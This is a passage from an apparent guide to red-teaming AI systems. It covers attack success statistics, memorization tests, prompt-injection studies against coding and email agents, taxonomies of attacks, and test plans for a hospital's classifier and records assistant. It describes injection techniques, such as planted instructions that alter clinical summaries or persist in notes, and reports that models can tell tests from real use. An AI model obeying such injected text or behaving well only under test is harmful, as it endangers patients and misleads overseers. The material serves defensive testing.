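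N is the number of unseen texts. If N is 99 and none of them scores as high as the text being tested, the p-value is 1%. Testers who want a false-alarm rate of 0.1% need at least 999 unseen texts.

An experiment on OLMo 2 32B used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the model's training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its cutoff. The model correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages. The false-alarm rate, calculated from the unseen passages, was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate could reflect ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the extraction rate was 0.74% and the false-alarm rate was 0.04%. The latter came from a single match, in text the model had probably seen.

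Unseen text is hard to find because new books quote old ones. One comparison book, a recent *Hunger Games* novel, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", so the researchers had to remove such passages before setting a threshold.

Cooper and colleagues compared older books with later ones by the same authors, using Llama 3.1 70B. By this measure, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3% of the book had at least a 95% chance of appearing word for word within 100,000 tries. Some of the rest was so unlikely that generating it at 1,000 tries a second would take several times the age of the universe. The researchers therefore call a text "extractably memorized" only if it passes the comparison and would appear within a realistic number of tries. A text that fails the comparison may still be memorized, since another prompt might produce it.

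For comparison, Ahmed and colleagues' production-model study tested only one novel published after the models' training, and none of the models could continue its opening. One book is too few to calculate a false-alarm rate, but chance can't plausibly explain a near-exact passage of 6,658 words when the prompts supplied only the opening.

Comparing results with text the model has never seen matters much more when the matches are short. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper, one of the researchers behind both studies above, criticizes the paper in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026). The 85–90% figure counts matches as short as five words, pooled from 100 outputs for each excerpt, and the prompts included a detailed summary about half as long as the excerpt. Cooper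 accepts that the longest passages, of hundreds of words, are genuine extraction. But the study did not run its procedure on books the models had never seen, so nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% is memorization.

### What white-box access adds

Each level of access helps with both tests:

| Access | Membership inference | Extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Estimate a record's probability from many sampled outputs | Count matches over many tries |
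| Scores | Calculate the loss from one query | Calculate the chance of a passage from one query |
| Weights | Use gradients and activations as further evidence | Control how the model chooses tokens, and run it without filters |
| Training data and code | Train close reference models | Choose known training texts and confirm matches |

Many commercial services do not return scores, according to *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026). Without scores, the attack in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) has to sample repeatedly. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) reports a text-only attack that matched or beat leading white-box attacks on existing benchmarks, though some benchmarks of this kind have the date problem described earlier. The paper also reports that newer OpenAI models, such as GPT-4o, were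 more resistant.

Researchers disagree about how much gradients and activations add to membership inference. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) cites a result that the best possible attack depends mainly on the loss, which would make black-box attacks that see the model's output scores nearly as effective as white-box ones. *G-Drift MIA* (2026) reports that attacks using gradients and activations consistently outperformed black-box attacks on older image networks, but notes that existing white-box attacks are often only modestly accurate.

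A good reference model may help more than gradients. In the OLMo experiment, the best attack without a reference had an AUC of 0.566. The AUC was 0.603 with the published model from before the final training stage as the reference, and 0.745 with a model retrained on the same data in a different order. Banaei and colleagues did not test gradients, so their results don't show which helps more. Still, a red team should ask for the training data and code as well as the weights.

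Testers who have the weights can extract text using search methods that commercial services do not offer. Ahmed and colleagues cite an experiment that reproduced the whole first *Harry Potter* book almost exactly from Llama 3.1 70B by keeping several possible continuations at each step. Someone with only text access could never have found most of the memorized text in *The Da Vinci Code*, because its probabilities were too low for it to appear in sampled outputs.

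## Measuring attack success and interpreting failed attacks

An attack success rate depends on the attack and the system, but also on what testers count as a success, how many tries they allow and who judges the results. Testers should decide those last three before the first attempt, because someone who has already seen results can choose the definition that gives the figure they want, or stop testing once they have it.

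### Defining success

Testers usually start with a list of goals, such as 50 requests that a chatbot should refuse, and try each goal several times. They can then report the share of tries that succeeded or the share of goals they achieved at least once. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that published "attack success rates" measure success per goal, although the name suggests success per attack.

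*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter measure, which counts a goal as achieved only if every try succeeds. An attack that works on 90% of tries will almost always succeed at least once in ten, but it will succeed all ten times only about 35% of the time. The stricter figure matters to an attacker who gets only one chance and so needs a reliable attack.

The attack goals must also be things the system's owner wants to prevent. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Only one of the ten requests in the "political activities" category clearly broke OpenAI's policy, so a high success rate in that category is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

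*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the company Scale AI writes its scoring rules before testing. Graders rate the request before they read the answer, because a request looks more malicious after a dangerous answer than after a harmless one. They also score each conversation as a whole, since an attacker can collect a working tool in pieces that each look harmless.

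### How the number of tries changes the figure

If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, as with extracting memorized text. When p is 1%, that chance is 28% for 32 tries, 63% for 100 and 98% for 392.

Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a comparison of two attacks' success rates. One jailbreak sent each request 392 times under various settings and scored 89%. A gradient-based attack scored 31%, but was measured on only one answer per request. Because of this difference, the figures don't show which attack is better.

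Repeating a request can work even without an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unaltered request to a small Llama 2 model 50 times, at a setting that made its answers very random, and 83% of the requests got at least one answer that counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the earlier comparison scored 88% on that model with about the same number of tries, though with a different judge. A red team should therefore repeat the plain request as often as it tries the attack and report both results.

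Changing the number of tries can also reverse a ranking of attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared an attack that rewrites requests with one that wraps them in a story. They first allowed the rewriting attack up to 25 answers per request and the story attack only one. The success rates were 64% for rewriting and 32% for the story. With a limit of five answers each, the rates were 16% for rewriting and 66% for the story. The researchers had also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole reversal. Papers can help readers by reporting success rates for more than one number of tries, as *PISmith* does for one and ten.

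Testers shouldn't apply the formula to an average success rate, because some scenarios are harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks on two agents each succeed on 1% of tries overall. On the first agent, every scenario has a 1% chance of being broken on each try. On the second, one scenario in 100 always breaks and the rest never do. After 32 tries at each scenario, the attacker has broken 28% of the scenarios on the first agent and only 1% on the second.

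Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate this variation from a small number of tries, n, and use it to predict the result of a larger number, N:

share broken after N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − share broken after n tries) × (n/N)^α

The exponent α is small when many targets are nearly unbreakable. If attacks break 40% of targets within 100 tries and α is 0.3, the formula predicts that they will break 70% within 1,000. In the researchers' tests, predictions for 1,000 tries based on the first 100 were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. However, *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success rates do not follow a clean curve of this kind, so testers should label such predictions as estimates.

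### Errors by the judge

The choice of judge can matter even more for jailbreaks than it did for reconstructed faces. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate across three small models was 96.0% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when the judge was a language model that checked whether the answers were specific and convincing. For one of the target models, 31 of 50 final answers only translated the request back into English, so the refusal-phrase judge had counted many harmless answers as successes.

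No judge was always the strictest. A third judge, a trained classifier, scored the translation attack at 62.7% but the story attack at 0%, while the language model scored the story attack at 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues had not checked the language model against human labels either.

Testers can estimate how much a judge distorts the result. If r is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then:

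measured rate = t × r + f × (1 − r)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge classifies 80% of the answers from each system correctly, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on them, which makes the second system look safer. On the first, it counts 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. On the second, it counts 76% and 16%, so the measured rate is 46%.

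People should label a sample of answers from each system and each attack to find t and f. The testers can then correct the result with r = (measured rate − f) / (t − f).

False alarms also add up over many tries. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed tries as successes, and its mistakes are independent, it will report success on 39.5% of goals after 50 tries at each, even if every try failed. Where the goal is an action, a program can often check the result directly, for example by looking for a transfer in a test bank account. If an AI judge guides the attacker's search, a different judge should score the outcome, because the search may have exploited the first judge's mistakes.

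### What it means when every attack fails

Suppose testers make 300 attempts and all of them fail. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

Dividing 3 by the number of tries gives nearly the same answer. The last column below assumes that the true rate is at the limit:

| Tries, all failed | 95% upper limit | Chance that 100 more tries include a success |
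|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The calculation assumes independent tries. In July 2026 the firm Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. The tests used three Claude models in "auto mode", in which a classifier replaces requests for human approval. None of the 720 attempts succeeded, according to an Anthropic announcement quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. If the tries were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be 0.4%. But repeating one scenario reveals little about the others. Counting each scenario once gives an upper limit of about 4% for the share of similar scenarios in which an attack would succeed within ten tries.

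Even that limit covers only scenarios chosen in the same way as the 72. In August, the security researcher wunderwuzzi (2026) described an attack designed for this product in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley) reports that one version succeeded in three of five runs, and that two configurations of another succeeded in three of five and four of five. Five runs are enough to show that the attack can work, but not to establish a precise rate, because three successes are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. Anthropic responded that the product was behaving as designed, according to *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026).

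The toy spam filter shows why an upper limit on the success rate of one set of attacks doesn't apply to an attacker who adapts. A message with "free" and "pills" gets through only if the spammer adds both "meeting" and "invoice". Suppose a tester makes 300 attempts, each time adding two random words from a 10,000-word dictionary. Only one of about 50 million pairs works, so all 300 will almost certainly fail. The tester can correctly report that random pairs succeed less than 1% of the time, but a spammer who knows the weights will pick the right pair on the first try.

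The earlier results for GPT-5 Mini show the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. OpenAI says its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, which is one reason it trained GPT-Red.

Testers can still calculate an upper limit on the success rate of one kind of adaptive attacker by counting each complete search as one trial. He, Wang and colleagues (*PIPETTE*, 2026) ran a search of up to 250 attempts on each of 40 tasks against an agent they had trained to resist injections. The search failed on all 40, which gives an upper limit of about 7% for that search on similar tasks. A different search of about the same length succeeded on one of the 40. Both searches used a small model to write the attacks, so a stronger model might do better.

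Research cited in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) has found that recent language models can often distinguish tests from real use. Good behavior in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behavior in real use.

### When thousands of attacks use the same few techniques

A large collection of successful attacks can also be misleading. He et al. compared two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 agent tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working prompt injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282.

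The researchers then trained copies of the target model on each collection. They used either reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agent for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection, or imitation of correct actions. They tested the trained agents on 40 tasks from another benchmark, using three attacks that had played no part in the training. The table shows the share of tasks hijacked by whichever of the three attacks did best:

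| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

In three of the four comparisons, the agent trained on PISmith's larger collection was easier to hijack than the one trained on RL-Hammer's. The study did not find that such training is worse than no training.

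The differences are also small in absolute terms. The largest is 19 hijacked tasks against 11 (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*), and the others are one or two tasks. If two equally vulnerable agents each faced a separate random set of 40 tasks, a gap of at least eight would appear about one time in ten. The researchers also picked tasks on which simple attacks had already beaten the untrained Qwen3-4B, so the percentages don't estimate the risk on ordinary tasks.

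He and colleagues suspect that both attackers kept rewording a few techniques, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. Both attackers had rules meant to encourage variety, but they measured differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that the attacker could satisfy these rules by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

To test this suspicion, the researchers had one language model describe the technique behind each successful attack. They condensed the descriptions into a list, and a second model graded how well the list explained unseen attacks. As the collections of attacks grew, the grades soon stopped rising for RL-Hammer and stayed flat or fell for PISmith. This suggests that later attacks added few relevant techniques, but the researchers did not count duplicates directly or check the grader against human judgments.

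PIPETTE is an attacker that earns an extra reward for working attacks that its list doesn't yet cover. It produced the largest collection of injections against Qwen3-4B (8,299), and the agents trained against it were the hardest to hijack in all four comparisons, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. A red team should group its successful attacks by technique, have people check the groups, and report the number of techniques alongside the number of successes.

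An agent can also have a low hijack rate because it gives up easily. After imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama-8B completed 15.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 40.2%. Testers need to measure ordinary performance along with attack success.

### What a test report must state

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. Readers usually can't correct these problems later unless the testers logged each attempt. Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping every prompt and response in order, including failed calls and retries.

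The report should also list which safeguards were on. For example, The Decoder notes that a 0% attack success rate for Claude Opus 5 holds only with auto mode on.

These entries describe an invented test of an email agent:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System | Version of October 3, with the injection filter on and human approval off |
| Goal | Make the agent send a marked test file to an outside address |
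| Access | Text sent and received, plus a description of the filter; no weights or filter scores |
| Budget | 60 scenarios, up to 100 tries each, stopping at the first success; two testers for three weeks |
| Adaptation | A language model rewrote the injection after each failure, using instructions written for this filter |
| Judge | A program read the mail server's log; people checked 200 tries and found no errors |
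| Successes | 3 of 60 scenarios (5%, with 95% limits of 1% and 14%), all using one technique |
| Failures | 57 scenarios withstood all 100 tries; 43 tries crashed, and the team reran them |
| Ordinary use | The agent completed 71% of normal tasks with the filter on and 78% with it off |
| Not tried | Injections in images or attachments, attacks that continue across sessions, gradient attacks |

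## Choosing the attacks a red team must run

A red team rarely has time to run every kind of attack, so someone has to decide what to leave out. Published lists of attacks are a useful starting point, but each has gaps. Owners also can't learn from a general list who is likely to attack their system or what harm would follow.

### What the main lists include

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues gives each type of attack an identifier and groups them by the attacker's goal. It covers all three classic attacks but leaves out failures that involve no attacker, such as ordinary inaccuracy. It does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on how an organization uses the system. Its index lists model extraction under predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast) but not under generative AI, although the distillation campaigns of 2026 targeted language models.

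MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, runs ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems. It follows the format of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of attacks on ordinary computer networks. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, the May 2026 release had 16 tactics (an attacker's aims at each stage), about 101 techniques and 57 case studies. In one case from 2020, Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that allocated cloud resources. The team queried the model until it could build a working copy, found inputs that the copy mishandled, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have denied.

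Cunningham and Dotter (2026) explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE now updates ATLAS every month and lets users separate emerging threats from mature ones. ATLAS includes only techniques supported by published research or a documented incident, so it omits attacks that nobody has reported.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit, ranks the top ten risks for applications built on language models. SC Media lists the 2026 risks, in order, as prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in document retrieval, and improper output handling. Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. Perturbed images and model inversion do not have their own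 entries. OWASP also has a list for agents and one for machine learning in general, but ai-era.pages.dev's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, an unsigned reference page, describes the machine-learning list as a dormant draft.

OWASP (2026) tested its members' opinions against incident records for the first time. The project collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, according to the security company ReversingLabs. Practitioners' votes still made up about 75% of the Top 10 ranking, according to Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*.

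Prompt injection ranked first in OWASP's top ten, but incident counts alone would not have put it on the list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to stop injections, so few successful ones reach public databases. That is plausible, but the records can't confirm it, because they would also contain few injections if attackers rarely tried them.

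Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page does not mention prompt injection or resource exhaustion, though its general duty to resist outsiders who exploit "system vulnerabilities" could cover both. It also does not specify testers' level of access, the number of attempts or a maximum success rate for attacks.

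The article does not apply yet. After this year's amendments, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives December 2, 2027, as the start date for the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include hiring and credit assessment. The date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, is August 2, 2028.

| Attack | NIST taxonomy | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP language-model list | Article 15 |
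|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed inputs | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model inversion and membership inference | Yes | Yes | At most as part of information disclosure | As confidentiality attacks |
| Prompt injection | Yes | Yes | Yes, in first place | Not named |
| Resource exhaustion | By name only for predictive AI | Yes | Yes, in sixth place | Not named |
| Ordinary software flaws | No | Partly | Partly | General duty only |

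### Exhausting a system's resources

A resource-exhaustion attack makes a system do so much work that it slows down, stops or becomes too expensive to run. In MITRE ATLAS, *Denial of AI Service* covers attempts to stop a service with floods of requests or inputs that demand a lot of useless computation. *Cost Harvesting* covers attempts to run up the owner's bill with many cheap queries, a few very expensive ones, or prompts that make an agent waste resources. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* also includes copying a model through unlimited queries.

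Agents are especially exposed because many of them reread the whole conversation at every step. If each step adds t tokens and the agent takes k steps, then:

tokens read = t × k(k + 1)/2

If each step adds 2,000 tokens and the agent rereads all earlier tokens at every step, it reads 110,000 tokens in a 10-step task and 10.1 million in a 100-step task. A planted instruction that makes the agent take ten times as many steps therefore makes it read about 92 times as much. Caching, which reuses earlier calculations, reduces the computation needed for rereading but doesn't eliminate it.

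OWASP recommends quotas on the number of requests, but they won't stop this attack, which takes only one request. Testers should find the request that uses the most resources and compare its use with that of an ordinary request. They should then check that limits on steps, tokens and time stop it without locking out other users.

### Ordinary flaws around the model

Attackers may not need to fool the model if the software around it is insecure. Ray is a program that spreads AI work over many computers. In late 2023 its developers fixed several security flaws but left one part accepting jobs without checking who had sent them, because of a dispute over whether this was a flaw or a feature. Security scans therefore didn't look for it. Over seven months, unknown attackers used it to steal sensitive information and mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. MITRE (2024) cites an estimate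 of almost $1 billion for the cost of the hijacked machines and computing time.

Microsoft's red team found a similar problem in a video-processing application, where an outdated component allowed server-side request forgery. In this attack, an attacker gets a server to send requests to internal machines that outsiders can't reach. In a 2024 talk, the team said prompt injection gets the attention but traditional security failures still have "top billing". The summary in Thinkst's *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications* (2024) gives the example of login credentials left in the source code of a Copilot product.

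### Microsoft's experience with 100 products

The video case comes from the report by Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) on more than 100 products. They advise testers to start from the harm a system could do and then look for attacks that would cause it. The same language model could help write fiction or summarize patients' records, but a mistake in a patient's summary could do far more damage. The team also tests how systems respond to people who mean no harm, such as a distressed user who turns to a chatbot.

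Microsoft's red team found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient methods. Its report gives no count or percentage, so readers can't use it to estimate how often a simple attack will be enough. The mix of products may also have favored simple attacks. Only 24% were models, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. The rest were applications and features (45%), plugins (16%) and copilots (15%), all of which have more surrounding software to attack.

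The team uses automation to test more attacks, but relies on people to decide which risks matter and to judge answers that need expert knowledge. For example, a hospital would need clinicians to judge whether a misleading summary could change a patient's treatment.

### Filling in a coverage grid

A coverage grid has a row for each type of attack and a column for each level of access. The owner and the red team can fill it in as follows:

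1. List every route into the system and everything that comes out of it, including training data, software updates, logs and error messages. Cross out attacks that have no route.
2. For each remaining attack, name the people who could carry it out, what they know and what they would gain. Include staff, suppliers and anyone who writes text that the system reads.
3. Write down the worst realistic result. A rating of high, medium or low is usually enough, because owners rarely have the data to calculate a probability.
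4. Choose the level of access for each attack, using the steps at the end of the section on access.
5. Put the most harmful and easiest attacks first. For every attack left out, record the reason and what change would bring it back.

### A hospital's scan classifier

Suppose a hospital in the EU buys a classifier that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and moves likely cases to the front of the radiologists' queue. The hospital runs it on its own server. Every three months it retrains the classifier on its own patients' scans, taking the labels from radiologists' reports, and sends the new weights to the supplier. Some scans come from outside clinics.

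Diagnostic imaging software usually needs an outside assessment as a medical device, which makes it high-risk under the AI Act, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. So Article 15 will probably cover this classifier from August 2028. The hospital should not wait until then, because an attack today could put a patient with a collapsed lung at the back of the queue.

The numbers in this grid give the order of the tests:

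| Attack | Queries only | Partial inside access | Weights, data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software flaws | 1 | 1, with a staff login | 1, checking the model file |
| Poisoning | Skip | Skip | 2 |
| Resource exhaustion | 3 | Skip | Skip |
| Perturbed inputs | 4, as a check | Skip | 4 |
| Membership inference | Skip | Skip | 5 |
| Model inversion | Skip | Skip | Skip |
| Model extraction | Skip | Skip | Skip |
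| Prompt injection | No route | No route | No route |

Software flaws come first because an intruder who reaches the image server could swap two patients' scans or reorder the queue without having to fool the classifier. Testers should try to get in through a clinic's connection, then with an ordinary staff login. They should also scan the model file, because files in some formats can run hidden code when a program opens them.

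Poisoning is next because wrong labels could enter at every retraining. The testers need the data and code so they can poison an isolated copy at several doses. They also need the weights to inspect the bought model for a backdoor, since queries alone would reveal little about one when the testers don't know its trigger. They should send marked records only through a copy of the hospital's record system, because a fake patient in the real one could disrupt care.

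The classifier could also corrupt its own training data without an attacker. If radiologists tend to accept its answers, its mistakes return as labels in the next round of training. Article 15 requires developers to reduce such feedback loops in systems that keep learning. The hospital can measure the problem by having radiologists read some scans without seeing the classifier's answer and comparing the labels.

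To test for resource exhaustion, testers can send thousands of scans or one enormous file to a copy of the system. They don't need the weights, because a typical image network does about the same amount of calculation for every image of a given size. Most importantly, they should check whether scans still reach radiologists, in order of arrival, when the classifier stops.

Perturbed inputs come fourth because anyone who can edit a scan could also replace it. The one advantage of a faint perturbation to the attacker is that a radiologist who opens the scan later will see nothing wrong with it. The hospital has the weights, so a gradient attack takes little effort. One query-only attack is worth adding to check that the gradient attack works properly.

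Membership inference is on the list only because the retrained weights leave the hospital. Someone at the supplier who had a person's X-ray could use the weights to check whether that person had been a patient at the hospital. If the hospital kept the weights, it could skip this test, because the staff who see the classifier's scores can already open the patient records.

The hospital can leave out model inversion because the only classes are "collapsed lung" and "no collapsed lung". The attack would at best produce a typical X-ray of each kind, which would not identify a patient. The hospital can also leave out extraction because outsiders can't query the classifier and the supplier already has the weights. If outside doctors could upload scans through a website, the hospital would need to include extraction. Most of the partial-access cells are empty because the hospital can give its testers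 full access.

### The hospital's records assistant

The hospital also has an assistant built on a commercial language model, which the hospital uses through an online service and has not fine-tuned. The assistant reads patients' records, including referral letters and messages that patients send through a website. It answers clinicians' questions and drafts notes and letters for them to approve.

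The hospital controls the surrounding software but can't see the model's weights or training data:

| Attack | Text only | Filter settings, logs and permissions | Weights and training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software flaws | Skip | 1 | Not needed |
| Prompt injection | Skip | 2 | Unavailable |
| Injection that persists across sessions | Skip | 3 | Unavailable |
| Resource exhaustion | Skip | 4 | Not needed |
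| Jailbreaks by staff | 5, briefly | Skip | Unavailable |
| Poisoned language model | Skip | 6, limits on damage only | Unavailable |
| Membership inference and extraction of memorized text | Skip | Skip | Unavailable |
| Model extraction | Skip | Skip | Unavailable |

The first test is whether the assistant enforces each clinician's permissions. Testers can log in as a nurse on one ward and ask about a fictional patient on another. If the assistant reveals that patient's information, a curious employee could read anyone's records without any special attack.

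Prompt injection could do the most harm, since anyone who can send the hospital a message can write text that the assistant will read. Testers might try to make the assistant omit an allergy from a summary, or put one fictional patient's details in another's letter. A program can check the drafts for both errors. The testers should know how the filters work and revise their text after each failed attempt. They should also hide instructions in images of scanned letters.

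Approved notes become part of the record, so the assistant will read its own drafts later. An injected instruction could make the assistant copy it into a note, where it would keep working after someone deletes the original letter. Testers should approve a draft that contains the instruction and look for its effects in later sessions.

To test resource exhaustion, the red team can write a letter that makes the assistant search as many records as possible. Jailbreaks matter less here because the users are employees with named accounts, who could find most harmful information elsewhere. If the hospital opened the assistant to patients, the red team would need to test jailbreaks fully.

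The hospital can't inspect the language model for poisoning, so it should ask what checks the supplier has made. Testers can still check that the surrounding software would limit the damage from a poisoned model. They can skip tests for memorized patient data because the model never trained on the hospital's records, but they would need those tests if it were fine-tuned on them. Copying the model would mainly harm the supplier. Testers can't run gradient attacks on the model without its weights.

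Even when nobody has attacked the assistant, it may leave out an allergy. Clinicians should measure how often this happens on ordinary records, or the testers won't know which omissions their attacks caused.

One attack is missing from both grids. If the assistant drafts radiology reports and the classifier takes its labels from those reports, an instruction in a referral letter could make the assistant write a wrong draft, which could then give the classifier a wrong training label. Testers should run one such letter through copies of both systems, with a radiologist reviewing the draft as usual.

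### Checklists and open-ended attacks

Experts disagree about how much of this work to standardize. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) want AI red teams to adopt the methods of ordinary cybersecurity teams, such as written rules for each test, structured descriptions of likely attackers and formal procedures for reporting flaws. They argue that attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not it involves AI.

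A review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cybersecurity red teams found that none of the AI papers reported preparing for the test or scanning the system, and none of the cybersecurity papers reported attacking an AI component. The two fields may differ less in practice, since researchers often leave routine preparation out of their papers.

Sinha and colleagues also describe the opposing view, that AI differs so much from other software that borrowed procedures would impose the wrong structure on a quickly changing field. Bullwinkel and colleagues have found that existing frameworks are often too restrictive. They also distinguish red teaming from benchmarking, because a fixed set of questions can't reveal a kind of harm its designers never thought of.

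Unstructured testing also has problems. Feffer and Sinha (2024) warn in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", and they offer a bank of questions to guide testers. Both also worked on *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, so the two papers are not independent support for more structured testing.

A checklist helps a red team decide which types of attack to consider. Without one, the hospital might never have thought of resource exhaustion. But a checklist of particular prompts would be dangerous, because a model can resist every fixed prompt and still fail against an adaptive search, as GPT-5 Mini did. The hospital's plan should therefore require a search of a stated length, designed for its own filters, and let the testers choose the text.

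Lists also go out of date. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third place between OWASP's 2025 and 2026 editions, and unbounded consumption rose from tenth to sixth. An owner should review the grid whenever the system gains a new tool, data source or group of users, or when a new list appears.

### Tools

Free software can handle much of the routine work. Kaplan, Warnecke and Archibald (2025), in *BLACKICE*, describe a package of 14 open-source tools that testers can install together. These are among the most useful for the hospital:

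| Tool | Use |
|---|---|
| ART and CleverHans | Perturbed inputs for image classifiers and similar models |
| Fickling | Finding malicious code in model files |
| Garak | Running fixed sets of prompts against a language model |
| Promptfoo | Generating attacks for a particular application |
| PyRIT, from Microsoft | Building custom attacks and scoring the results |

The injection tests on the records assistant have to adapt to its filters, so they would need something like PyRIT and a tester who can write code for it.

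The capabilities that Kaplan and colleagues match to ATLAS don't include poisoning a training pipeline, membership inference or resource exhaustion, though they call the package's coverage comprehensive. ART has some poisoning and membership attacks that could help test the scan classifier. The hospital's testers would probably have to write their own tests for resource exhaustion and for the path from a referral letter to a wrong training label.
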